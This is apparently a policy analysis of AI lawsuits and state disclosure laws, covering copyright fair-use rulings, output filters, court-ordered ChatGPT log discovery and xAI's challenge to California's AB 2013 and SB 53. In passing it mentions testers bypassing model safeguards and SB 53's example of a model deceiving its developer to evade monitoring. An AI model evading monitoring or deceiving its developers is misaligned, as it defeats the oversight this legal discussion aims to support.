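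The contrary incentive, to keep records, is mostly inferred. After *Bartz*, a developer that buys its books will want to keep the receipts. If Breyer adopts the plaintiffs' proposed rule in *Mosaic*, a developer without a lawful source for each copy would have no defense, so it would have to keep thorough records. Those records would help an auditor who was allowed to see them. But the rule would also affect university researchers, who often work with huge collections that others have assembled from the web and who cannot trace every item. EFF warns that the rule would threaten uses that benefit the public.

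Copyright law also forbids removing notices that identify a work's author. This rule might have encouraged developers to keep records of where their data came from, but it has done little so far. Chhabria rejected such a claim against Meta, reasoning that if the copying was fair, Meta had no infringement to conceal. In September 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of similar claims in *Doe v. GitHub*, and Anthropic cited the decision to Lee the next day (PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026)).

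The argument over need in *Concord* could affect safety in a way that neither side has raised. Some researchers, including a team at Anthropic, have experimented with removing information about weapons from training data. A company that tells a court it needs essentially all public text would find it awkward to explain why it can leave out virology but not song lyrics. If courts favor companies that claim to need everything, lawyers may grow wary of selective filtering. If courts demand a reason for each kind of material, developers will get more practice at choosing what to include. Both outcomes are speculative.

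### Filters as evidence

Output filters matter in copyright cases. In *Bartz*, Anthropic had placed software between Claude and its users to block infringing answers, and Alsup relied on the absence of such answers. Meta benefited from having trained Llama not to repeat long passages. In *Concord*, Anthropic agreed in January 2025 to keep its lyrics filters and apply them to new models, and Lee approved the agreement. A federal court was therefore supervising a safeguard on a leading chatbot several months before the Raines sued OpenAI.

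The parents in *Raine* have already used these filters as evidence, contrasting ChatGPT's refusals over copyrighted books with its handling of suicide. The comparison is useful but inexact, because a program can check an answer against a list of known lyrics, but no such list exists for conversations that will harm a teenager.

A filter also changes only what users see. The model may still have memorised the song, or instructions for making a weapon, and someone who gets around the filter may be able to extract them. If courts give credit for clean outputs without asking what the model has retained, developers will have less reason to look for more lasting fixes. This is again an inference, though Lee's questions about outputs suggest that at least one judge wants to know more than whether the filter works.

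### Deleted files

The *Bartz* settlement requires the destruction of data that an auditor might one day want. If investigators later tried to establish whether Claude had learned something dangerous from a particular textbook, they would have to rely on Anthropic's records of what the company used, because the original files would be gone.

The loss is probably small, because copies of the pirate libraries exist elsewhere and the duty to preserve evidence overrides the duty to destroy the files. The settlement also produced some transparency, because the administrators published a searchable list of the books it covered so that authors could find out whether they could claim. The list shows what Anthropic downloaded, but not what it trained on. To protect both interests, the settlement could have had an independent custodian keep a sealed copy, or at least a catalogue of the files and how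 Anthropic used them.

### Outside researchers

Copyright law also creates a problem for people who test AI models from outside. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids bypassing technical controls on access to copyrighted works, including software. Researchers worried that a developer might use this law against someone who gets around a model's safeguards to study its biases or harmful answers. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the Copyright Office's advice, and supporters of such research asked for one.

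In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress denied the researchers' request for an exemption. The Copyright Office acknowledged that the research was important but concluded that an exemption would not solve the problems researchers described. Companies were suspending testers' accounts and enforcing restrictive terms of use, and neither practice depended on the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The reasoning is sound on this point, but the denial left researchers with no clear protection from copyright claims and none from the companies' terms. An existing exemption for good-faith security research covers software vulnerabilities, but it is uncertain how well it fits studies of harmful AI answers.

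The reasoning of both *Bartz* and *Kadrey* would support a researcher who copies a book to test whether a model has memorised it, because the copying has a new purpose and replaces no sales. Two arguments could hurt testers, though no court has applied either to them. If Lee accepts that users cause Claude to produce lyrics, a tester who coaxes out a whole song might be the infringer and would have to rely on fair use. The Third Circuit also held it against Ross that its staff had sought access to Westlaw under false pretences, one by posing as a lawyer in solo practice, as Brinsa recounts. Testers sometimes hide who they are so that a company will not treat them differently. They do not compete with the company, as Ross did with Westlaw, but a judge might still dislike the deception.

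### Does copyright slow risky development?

Some people who worry about advanced AI might welcome strict copyright rules, whatever the rules' purpose, because companies may build fewer large models, or build them more slowly, if training data becomes expensive and legally risky. The competing view is that large companies will pay and carry on, while smaller ones drop out.

The evidence so far favours the second view. Litigation stopped only one of the three developers, Ross, which closed in 2021, citing the cost of Thomson Reuters' suit, years before it lost. Its product found passages in court opinions, which is among the least dangerous uses of AI. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion and continued to train new models, and Meta paid no damages for its training. Chhabria called it ridiculous to suggest that rulings against developers would stop the technology, because companies that expect to earn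 so much from it will find a way to pay authors.

Ross had another difficulty besides money, because Thomson Reuters refused to sell a licence to a competitor. A rule that requires licences gives the owners of large collections a say in who may build AI systems, and nothing suggests they would choose the careful developers. The publishers' groups argue in *Mosaic* that a market for licensing text already works, is growing and benefits AI development. If they are right, requiring licences will not slow AI development much either. Alsup's ruling offers developers a cheaper route, which is to buy one copy of each book and scan it, but most universities and charities that study safety still cannot afford to buy millions of books.

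Copyright is also poorly suited to limiting dangerous capabilities. It protects an author's expression but not the underlying facts, so a publisher that refused to license its virology journals could not stop a developer from getting the same facts from another source. Market dilution comes closer to a constraint that tightens as models improve, since a more capable model floods the market faster. But it would penalise a developer whose model writes good detective stories, whether or not the model could also help somebody attack a power grid.

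Courts could, in principle, restrain AI developers much more strongly. They can order the destruction of infringing copies, so a judge who decided that a model contained such copies could order its developer to destroy the model. None of the three cases led to such an order. The threat of one would give copyright owners enormous bargaining power, which they would most likely use to get a higher price.

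## In re OpenAI: 56 outside briefs and millions of chat logs

In April 2025 a federal panel sent about a dozen copyright suits against OpenAI and Microsoft to one judge, Sidney Stein of Manhattan. The combined case, *In re OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, raises the same fair use question as *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, but many more outsiders have weighed in, filing 56 briefs. The court also ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million real ChatGPT conversations, which AI safety researchers would like to have.

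### Where the case stands

The New York Times, the Center for Investigative Reporting, The Intercept, the Daily News and the digital publisher Ziff Davis are suing OpenAI. The Authors Guild is also suing, together with writers who want to represent book authors as a class. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). The law sets minimum damages of $750 for most infringed works, so a complete win could cost the defendants more than $8 billion. OpenAI disputes whether the publishers own and properly registered millions of the articles.

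The publishers object to OpenAI copying their articles to train its models and to ChatGPT fetching web pages while it answers users. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) reports their argument that neither kind of copying is fair use. OpenAI answers that the publishers are confusing training with a separate browsing feature that lets ChatGPT discuss current news.

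Both sides have asked Stein to decide without a trial. The Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) reported in late November that the parties had filed their last briefs and that Stein would schedule a hearing next. He does not appear to have ruled yet. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, writes in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation* (2026) that the ruling will be the first on AI training in the Second Circuit, which covers New York, and the first anywhere on news publishers' claims.

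Unlike the *Kadrey* authors, the plaintiffs in New York had a study suggesting that AI-written books were displacing human ones, but Stein struck it from the evidence in October. *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Albanese, 2026) explains that OpenAI's lawyers had argued that the study's author failed to disclose a conflict over funding. The author denies the conflict, but the plaintiffs did not oppose the request to strike the study. A safety researcher who takes money from one developer and testifies against another should expect similar questions.

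### Who filed

Stein approved the 56 briefs on November 6, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). Judge Conway had refused four such briefs in *Garcia*. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) counts 29 briefs for the plaintiffs, 19 for the defendants and 8 for neither. Kang thinks the total is probably a record for a copyright case in a trial court. Kang writes for Authors Alliance, which filed one of the briefs for the defendants.

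Some reports give a total of 52. Albanese published that figure on November 3, when the briefs were still awaiting Stein's permission, and divided them 26, 18 and 8. The approved total has three more for the plaintiffs and one more for the defendants, probably because the early count missed a few that had just reached the docket.

The table gives examples of the filers, drawn mostly from Hendrix.

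| Kind of filer | For the plaintiffs | For OpenAI and Microsoft | For neither, or no side declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishers, authors and performers | Association of American Publishers, News/Media Alliance, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Writers Guilds, filmmaker Ken Burns | Authors Alliance, writer Kevin Kelly | Human Consent Foundation with Creative Artists Agency |
| AI companies, technology trade groups and investors | A group of AI startups | Midjourney, Runway, NetChoice, Chamber of Progress, Khosla Ventures | Venture capitalist Michael Moritz |
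| Libraries, advocacy groups and scholars | Open Markets Institute, economist Joseph Stiglitz, a group of copyright professors | American Library Association, American Council of the Blind, EFF, Public Knowledge | Wikimedia Foundation, Center for AI and Digital Policy, Sag |

Some of the briefs filed as neutral lean towards one side. The Human Consent Foundation and Creative Artists Agency, joined by the actor Cate Blanchett, say they advocate no outcome, but Hendrix points out that their argument for workable training licences favours the plaintiffs. In the *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), Sag supports neither party but argues that training was highly transformative and that the plaintiffs' claims of harm are largely unsupported. Wikimedia took a middle position, telling Stein that training was probably fair but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers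 probably was not.

AI companies filed on both sides. PayAuthors' *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (2026) notes that Midjourney, which makes image generators, is a defendant in other copyright suits and so has much the same interest as OpenAI. The startups that sided with the authors may hope for a rule that makes their larger rivals pay for data.

OpenAI used the briefs for publicity. On October 30 it posted excerpts from 20 filings that supported fair use, including Sag's, under the title "Fair use benefits everyone". The post did not mention Wikimedia's brief or any brief for the news plaintiffs.

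Former senator Rick Santorum and former representative Rick Boucher filed a joint brief for the defendants, and a group of House Democrats that included Jamie Raskin and Jerrold Nadler submitted a separate brief. The Justice Department had already filed in September, under a law that lets it tell any court what interest the federal government has in a case. Its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) describes that interest as developing "a robust and competitive artificial intelligence industry", and quotes President Trump's policy of enhancing American dominance in AI. The statement opened with the needs of the industry, although the federal government is the obvious body to speak for a public that faces large-scale risks from AI.

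### What they argued about

Most of the filers argued about who should be paid. According to Kang, Chamber of Progress sorted all 56 briefs by issue and found that the most common was whether a real market exists for training licences. Market dilution, the theory from *Kadrey*, came second, with at least 44 briefs addressing it. Chamber of Progress filed for the defendants, but it had little reason to exaggerate how often its opponents raised their best argument.

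The creative unions quoted an early OpenAI employee who predicted that authors of genre fiction would worry more about losing sales on Amazon as the company's models improved. Copyright Alliance (2026), a rights holders' group, argued that training serves no transformative purpose, that a licensing market already exists and that knowingly using pirated copies should count heavily against OpenAI.

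EFF replied that if readers buy AI-assisted romances instead of *Bridgerton*, copyright law gives the author of *Bridgerton* no right to stop them. Authors Alliance called market dilution ordinary competition and warned that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". This warning is a good reason for caution and applies equally to a broad ruling for OpenAI.

Sag makes the more unusual objection that individual rights are poorly suited to collective harms. If AI lowers authors' incomes in general, a suit by one author over one book is an awkward way to address it. The same problem largely applies to AI's dangers to the public, though authors at least have a copyright to sue over.

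The issue headings that Kang lists from the Chamber of Progress index are transformativeness, market harm, good faith, piracy and licensing. None concerns safety or oversight, which is unsurprising because the four fair use factors don't include whether a model is dangerous. But at least one filer works on those issues. In 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group in Washington, asked the Federal Trade Commission to halt further commercial releases of OpenAI's GPT-4. It filed in this case without declaring a side, so the 56 briefs are not solely a dispute between publishers and technology companies.

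A safety group could connect its concerns to fair use in at least one way. Midjourney and the video company Runway argue that the public benefits of training weigh strongly in favour of fair use, and the Supreme Court considered the public benefits of copying in *Google v. Oracle* (2021). If a judge can consider a model's benefits, a safety group could ask the judge to consider its dangers too. The argument would probably fail, because the Court also asked whether the benefits were related to copyright's aim of encouraging new expression, and a model's usefulness to somebody planning an attack is unrelated to that aim.

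### The orders to keep and hand over chats

The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often it had reproduced their work. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who supervises discovery in the case, ordered OpenAI to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted, even those users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that this violated its promises to users, but Stein upheld the order at a hearing on June 26, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* (2025).

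OpenAI told users it was storing the conversations separately and that only a small, audited legal and security team could access them, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sam Altman raises privacy concerns over judge's order* (2025). Altman also called for an "AI privilege" to protect what people tell a chatbot. Such a privilege would be popular, but depending on its terms, it could also keep a killer's conversations from the victim's family in cases like the suit by Suzanne Adams's estate.

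The duty to keep new conversations ended on September 26, 2025. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the Times still wanted the company to keep a set of data from April to September of that year.

The two sides fought separately over the plaintiffs' access to the preserved chats. OpenAI says it resisted an early request for more than a billion conversations. The Decoder reported that the Times later asked for 120 million and OpenAI offered 20 million. OpenAI then objected to handing over all 20 million in full. It proposed targeted searches and general usage statistics instead, which the Times rejected, according to dig.watch's *New York Times lawsuit prompts OpenAI to strengthen privacy protections*. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample after removing information that identified users.

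OpenAI objected mainly that the order exposed highly personal conversations of people who had nothing to do with the case. Dane Stuckey, its head of information security, promised users that the company would fight any attempt to make the chats public. The Times answered that nobody's privacy was at risk, because OpenAI would anonymise the chats itself and a protective order would cover them (Fox News' *OpenAI accuses NY Times of wanting to invade millions of users' privacy*). Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, said in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect all this data.

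In December 2025, OpenAI took its objections to Stein (OpenAI, 2025). The objections evidently failed, since by October 2026 OpenAI was citing both sides' findings about such chats. The users were not parties to the case, so they had to rely on OpenAI to argue for them, although OpenAI also had its own reasons to keep the logs from the Times.

OpenAI was right that most of the chats had no bearing on the case, but a targeted search would have shown only that ChatGPT sometimes copies articles. The plaintiffs also needed to know how often it does, a rate that OpenAI now relies on too. Calculating that rate requires including the chats in which ChatGPT copied nothing.

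### What the public learned

According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI told Stein that its expert had found 24 cases of word-for-word copying in a sample of 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000, and that the publishers' own experts had found similarly tiny rates.

Microsoft produced 8.2 million conversations with its Copilot chatbot, chosen because they mentioned the publishers' websites. *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that an expert for the publishers found 59,545 conversations, or about 0.7 percent, that shared at least 16 words with news content Copilot had drawn on. This share is hard to compare with OpenAI's figure because Microsoft's sample was much more likely to contain news articles, and a 16-word match is a lower bar than the copying OpenAI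 described.

The rates are reassuring about copyright but are a poor measure of safety. Sag argues that a court should judge a model by what it writes under realistic conditions. This makes sense for a newspaper, which loses no readers over a passage that only an expert can extract, but much less for weapon instructions, because someone who wants them may try as hard as the expert did. A chatbot that gave such instructions once in every 830,000 conversations would still do so about 1,200 times in a billion.

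Emails unsealed in the case in September 2026 also show that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that publishers face an "existential threat" from AI products that are "largely substitutive" (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case*). One consultant said the remark probably destroys the fair use defense. A lawyer called the documents damaging but not decisive, which seems closer to the truth, since both California judges found training highly transformative. Disclosure rules would not have produced this email, because they usually require a company to summarize what it does, and Turley wrote candidly because he was not writing for the public.

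OpenAI also admitted in its arguments to Stein that it had used a blocklist to filter the publishers' websites out of its data. The same method could presumably exclude sites with detailed information about pathogens, though the same facts scattered across other websites would be harder to find.

Most of the evidence remains secret. The protective order covers the 20 million chats, and both OpenAI's brief and the news publishers' 76-page reply are public only with redactions. In *Lugosch v. Pyramid* (2006), the Second Circuit held that the public has a strong presumptive right to see documents that parties submit with a summary judgment motion. The public has no such right to papers that the parties only exchange in discovery, which is partly why the emails came out and the chats did not. So outsiders mostly see what one side thought would help it win, and only if the judge finds no good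 reason to keep it sealed.

### Can discovery replace disclosure rules?

If lawsuits already force AI companies to hand over emails and chat logs, legislators might see less need for laws that make them publish safety information. This view has some merit, because a company cannot refuse a discovery order just to keep a secret. Its opponent also has the motive and money to check what it hands over, while a published safety report often has no such reader.

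But the opposing party checks only what is relevant to its lawsuit. The ChatGPT sample runs from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Fox News, so it includes the first six months of GPT-4o, the model in many of the injury suits. The Raines' best figure for how often GPT-4o's safeguards failed comes from a set of test conversations. The 20 million chats could show how often the safeguards failed with real users who mentioned suicide. The chats would be less useful for studying how someone deteriorates over months, as Adam Raine allegedly did, because the sample will rarely include many conversations from the same person.

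The newspapers' experts had no reason to look for any of this, and safety researchers outside a lawsuit cannot demand the data because they have no right to discovery. Protective orders typically limit material to the lawsuit and the people working on it. A researcher hired by the Times could search the chats for copied articles, but could not use them to publish a paper on how ChatGPT talks to suicidal teenagers. The families in the San Francisco cases are better placed, because they can demand logs from OpenAI in their own lawsuits.

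Discovery is also slow, even for rich plaintiffs. In July 2026 the news organisations asked for sanctions against OpenAI, accusing it of deleting ChatGPT logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's answers for the organisations' content (Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). The accusation is unproven, but if it is true, OpenAI had the kind of tool an outside auditor would want, and some of the best-funded litigants in the country took two years to learn that it existed. If developers had been required to describe such tools, and had complied, everyone would have learned about them at the same time.

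So discovery is a poor substitute for disclosure rules, though a good supplement to them. It reaches only companies that somebody has sued, and a settlement can end it at any time. It is useful for testing whether a company's public account of itself is true, which works best if the company has had to publish one.

The parties could agree, or the judge could order, that a neutral expert run a few safety searches on the sample of chats and release only the totals. This would make discovery more useful to outsiders without publishing anyone's chats. Nobody in this case appears to have proposed it, and OpenAI could reasonably object that a copyright suit gives the court no grounds to ask about suicide or weapons. Users might also object, because they were told their conversations would be used only for the lawsuit.

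The dispute over the logs may also leave less evidence for later cases. TechRepublic reported that organisations were rushing to get agreements under which OpenAI stores none of their prompts or answers. Privacy advocates like Kriger would welcome this, and for most conversations they are right. But developers also use the logs to investigate misuse, and the woman in *Doe* learned from them what ChatGPT had told the man she says was stalking her. If companies respond to the order by keeping as little as possible, people harmed by someone else's chatbot conversations will have a much harder time proving it.

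## xAI's lawsuits against state AI laws

In *In re OpenAI*, publishers had to sue and go through a long fight over discovery to learn how one company had built its models. A California law takes a more direct approach by requiring every developer to publish a summary of its training data. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, has sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asking the federal courts to block the law as unconstitutional. The case, *xAI v. Bonta*, concerns training data, but the judges' reasoning could also affect whether states can make developers publish their plans for preventing disasters. In 2026 xAI also sued Colorado over a law about discrimination by AI systems.

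### What developers have to publish

AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. Anyone who offers Californians a generative AI system, even a free one, must post a "high-level summary" of the data used to train it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the law's list of twelve topics the summary must cover. Developers must name the sources or owners of their datasets, give the datasets' approximate size, and say whether they include copyrighted material, personal information or text generated by another AI system. They must also say whether they cleaned or modified the data, and why.

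The law covers systems released as far back as 2022. It exempts some security, aviation and military systems, but not small companies. It contains no penalty of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through a general law against unfair competition (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

Developers have disclosed little so far. OpenAI's summary covers its systems as a group and lists broad sources such as public material, data from partners and information from users. xAI has also posted a summary, which is about as general. An illustrator couldn't learn from it whether Grok was trained on a particular drawing.

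The law could still help with safety. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research group that also filed in the OpenAI copyright case, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that removing certain data is probably the best safeguard against models that help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has done this unless the developer discloses something about its data. AB 2013 does require disclosures about data cleaning, but a developer could probably comply by writing that it filters out harmful content, and a weapons expert would learn almost nothing from that.

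### Trade secrets and vague words

xAI's first claim is that California is taking its property. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use, and the Supreme Court has recognised that trade secrets can be property. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that the law's reach back to 2022 could strengthen this claim, because companies built those older models before they knew they would have to disclose anything.

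Judge Jesus Bernal, a federal trial judge in California, refused a preliminary injunction on March 4, 2026. He accepted that details about a dataset could, in theory, be a trade secret. But xAI had never identified the secrets it would have to reveal, and Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes his criticism of its "generalized, abstract" pleading. xAI now tells the appeals court that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. This argument is plausible for a source nobody else has thought of, but hard to believe for "public internet data". OpenAI and Anthropic both posted summaries without suing.

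xAI also argued that the law is too vague to follow, because it leaves "dataset" and "data point" undefined and its list of topics is open-ended. Bernal noticed that xAI had used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its own complaint. He thought that twelve specific topics made the phrase "high-level summary" clear enough for now, though he left room for xAI to prove otherwise with evidence.

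If xAI won on either of these grounds, AB 2013 might be struck down, but most other disclosure laws would probably survive. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, lets developers black out trade secrets, which makes the law less vulnerable to the property claim but also limits what the public learns. The free speech claim threatens other laws much more.

### Three tests for forced speech

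Courts apply one of three First Amendment tests to a disclosure law. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) sets out all three.

Strict scrutiny, the compelling-interest test that a judge applied to Colorado's social media warnings, is the hardest for a state to pass. Courts usually apply it to laws that dictate what someone has to say, and few survive it.

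Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The test comes from *Central Hudson* (1980), a case about New York's ban on advertisements promoting electricity use. The state must have a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance that interest without being more extensive than necessary.

The most lenient test, which most disclosure laws pass, comes from *Zauderer* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require the missing information. Under *Zauderer*, a state can make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the duty is reasonably related to a substantial interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

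Judges have recently become stricter about what counts as "uncontroversial". In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to notices that California required from crisis pregnancy centers, because the notices concerned abortion. Later courts extended this reasoning to scientific disputes and struck down cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate. A state would likewise struggle to make a developer print a warning that its model might help somebody start a pandemic, since experts disagree about how likely that is.

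Bernal treated the summaries AB 2013 requires as commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models. A hospital, for instance, might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. xAI objected that California's real aim was to root out bias and so influence what Grok says. Bernal replied that the passage xAI relied on came from a labour federation that supported the bill, and that the law does not dictate what developers' models should say.

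Bernal then chose intermediate scrutiny over *Zauderer*, because the Supreme Court has seldom used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertisements. But the Ninth Circuit, whose precedents bind him, held in 2019 that *Zauderer* applies even when nobody has been misleading. In that case it upheld a Berkeley, California, rule that made shops tell customers about radiation from mobile phones. Bernal therefore seems to have held the state's law to a stricter test than xAI was entitled to. xAI still lost, but he wrote that it had a "distinct possibility" of winning with more evidence.

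### The appeal

xAI told the Ninth Circuit that the only interest California had offered was "consumer curiosity", which Bernal himself had said is generally not enough (MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026)). California answered that information to help people choose a product is "classic commercial speech" (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)).

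The judges heard argument on November 18, 2026. According to Popular AI, which cites Reuters, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. A customer might find almost anything about a company useful, including its salaries or its executives' private doubts, so usefulness to customers would set little limit. California could answer that it may demand only facts about the product itself. That limit would still cover training data but could exclude some safety disclosures, as the discussion of SB 53 will show.

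The court had not ruled by November 28. In the meantime, the law remains in force, and Bernal has paused the case in his court. The appeal is only about a preliminary injunction, so the reasoning matters more than the result. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* points out that even a ruling for California under intermediate scrutiny would give companies a stronger basis for suing over other disclosure laws than a ruling under *Zauderer* would.

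### The nearest precedents

xAI's best precedent is a case that another of Musk's companies won. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories of posts such as hate speech, racism and misinformation. The judges applied strict scrutiny. They thought a state might well be able to make a platform publish its existing rules, but this law also made it take a position on politically charged subjects, using categories that the state had chosen.

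The new panel has to follow *X Corp.* but can decide that AB 2013 is different, and the difference looks fairly clear. A company that reports how many data points it used, and whether it licensed them, takes no position on anything. xAI's best counterexamples are the duties to explain how the data furthers the system's "intended purpose" and why the developer cleaned it. These require reasons, but a developer can give them without saying anything about politics.

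Another Ninth Circuit ruling is less helpful to AI safety laws. California had required online services to report on the risks their products posed to children and how they were addressing those risks. The court blocked that law under strict scrutiny too, because companies had to give opinions about harmful content in the reports.

The latest precedent comes from a challenge by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, to two California climate disclosure laws. A trial judge refused to block them. In November 2026 the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. It temporarily blocked the requirements to report other indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*.

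This split fits a distinction that Sokhansanj and Arnold recommend to legislators, between asking a company for facts and asking it for judgments. A company can measure the fuel it burns, but it has to make many assumptions to say how climate change might affect its profits. Indirect emissions fall in between, because a company often has to estimate what its suppliers and customers emit. If the distinction holds, AB 2013 is mostly safe, because it mostly asks for facts.

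### Two duties in SB 53

SB 53 is more exposed to legal challenge because it deals with risk. It requires the largest developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework explaining how they check whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people, and what they do to prevent one. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. One example is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

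The framework would probably survive under *Zauderer* if the judges saw it as factual. Much of it is, such as whether a company tests its models for help with bioweapons before release. *X Corp.* suggests that a state can make a company publish its existing policies, and the company writes the framework in its own words. But the company must also state which risks it considers serious enough to act on, and the ruling on children's safety treated such statements as opinion. California could reply that the children's law made companies judge other people's content, whereas SB 53 requires them to assess what their own product can do.

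Intermediate scrutiny would make California prove more. Preventing mass deaths is a substantial interest, but a developer could argue that it should only have to show its framework to a regulator in private. The state's best answer is that publication lets outside experts find weaknesses a small state office would miss, and lets everyone see whether the company does what it promised. That argument is strong, and the publication requirement would probably survive. Under strict scrutiny, the developer's objection could well defeat the requirement, because a private filing would restrict the company's speech less and might protect the public nearly as well.

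The duty to report incidents would do better at every level of scrutiny. Whether a model disabled its monitoring is a question of fact, even if the developer must use some judgment to decide which incidents are serious enough to report. The report goes to the government and stays largely confidential, so it is already the less intrusive option. The duty might even survive strict scrutiny, because California needs to know about an emergency to respond to it.

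Bernal allowed a lower level of scrutiny for AB 2013 because the law gives customers information, which confidential incident reports do not. A court that took his reasoning literally might decide that incident reports are not commercial speech and apply strict scrutiny to them. California's best defense would be *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025), in which the Ninth Circuit treated drug companies' reports to a state agency as commercial speech, although the agency later published much of what it received. xAI tries to distinguish *Stolfi* by contrasting reports to the government with disclosures to the public, which would make it awkward for xAI to attack incident reports later.

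So the courts' preference for facts over judgments would protect the narrower duty and put the broader one at risk. This is a problem for oversight, because a developer's own opinion of how dangerous its model is may be the most useful thing it can disclose. Legislators could partly solve this by requiring developers to publish test results instead of conclusions. Developers would report what they tested, how many times and with what scores, and readers would judge the danger for themselves.

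### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's RAISE Act has requirements similar to SB 53's, and Transformer lists Illinois's SB 315 among the laws at risk. A Ninth Circuit ruling would be persuasive, not binding, in those states, but it would be one of the first appeals court decisions on AI disclosure, and lawyers challenging the states' laws would cite it. New York could cite more favorable precedents. In 2001, the Second Circuit applied *Zauderer* to a law that required manufacturers to label products containing mercury, although the manufacturers had not deceived anyone.

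If the circuits disagreed, the Supreme Court might take up the question, and its ruling would apply to every state and to Congress, where a bipartisan group in the House has proposed a federal law on training data. xAI seems to want such a ruling. In March 2026 it filed an amicus brief in a Supreme Court case from the Ninth Circuit, arguing that laws compelling speech typically call for strict scrutiny (*Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026)). It would hardly have needed to do this if it only wanted to avoid publishing a vague summary. xAI is acting as what lawyers call a repeat player, a party that cares as much about the legal rule as about the result of one case.

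A broad win for xAI is unlikely. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, told Transformer that the company's chances were "probably pretty low" but that the consequences of a win could be enormous. Even a short delay would matter, because if a court suspends a disclosure law for a year while it considers the arguments, developers may release several generations of models before the public learns anything about them.

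### Who filed briefs

Safety groups took part in this appeal in a way they had not in the copyright cases. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that works to make new technology safer, and 28 scholars and organisations filed a brief supporting California. The *Brief of Amici Curiae Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology* (2026) compares a training data summary to the ingredients list on a food packet. It points out that xAI's lawyers also compared training data to ingredients when arguing that the data was a trade secret.

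LASST described its interest as balancing innovation with security and public safety. Its partners, whose interests were broader, included child safety advocates, privacy groups such as EPIC and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, and trade associations from the entertainment industry. The brief used examples from public health, child safety and privacy to show that California's interest went beyond curiosity. For instance, researchers have found images of child sexual abuse in several well-known training datasets, and parents might reasonably want to know whether a chatbot on their child's phone was trained on one of them.

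These examples suit the law better than large-scale risk would. Arguments about consumers and plain facts fare better under *Zauderer*, so a safety organisation has a reason to present its case that way. But a court could then uphold AB 2013 purely because it helps shoppers, and that ruling would do little to help defend a law like SB 53.

In another brief, CAIDP, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and several prominent researchers argued that nobody can properly assess a model from its answers alone. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) quotes their list of problems that can stay hidden when training data is secret. One is "benchmark contamination", the presence of test questions in the training data, which matters for safety because developers use tests to decide whether a model is ready for release. However, a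 summary that says "public internet data" would not reveal this problem.

The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which defends free speech, also supported California. Its support carries some weight because the law compels speech. According to the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it claimed an interest in helping people make informed decisions "as both consumers and citizens" and asked for a relaxed test for laws that spread accurate information about commercial products. The mention of citizens helps the case for safety laws, because someone who never uses a chatbot may still want to know whether its developer is careful.

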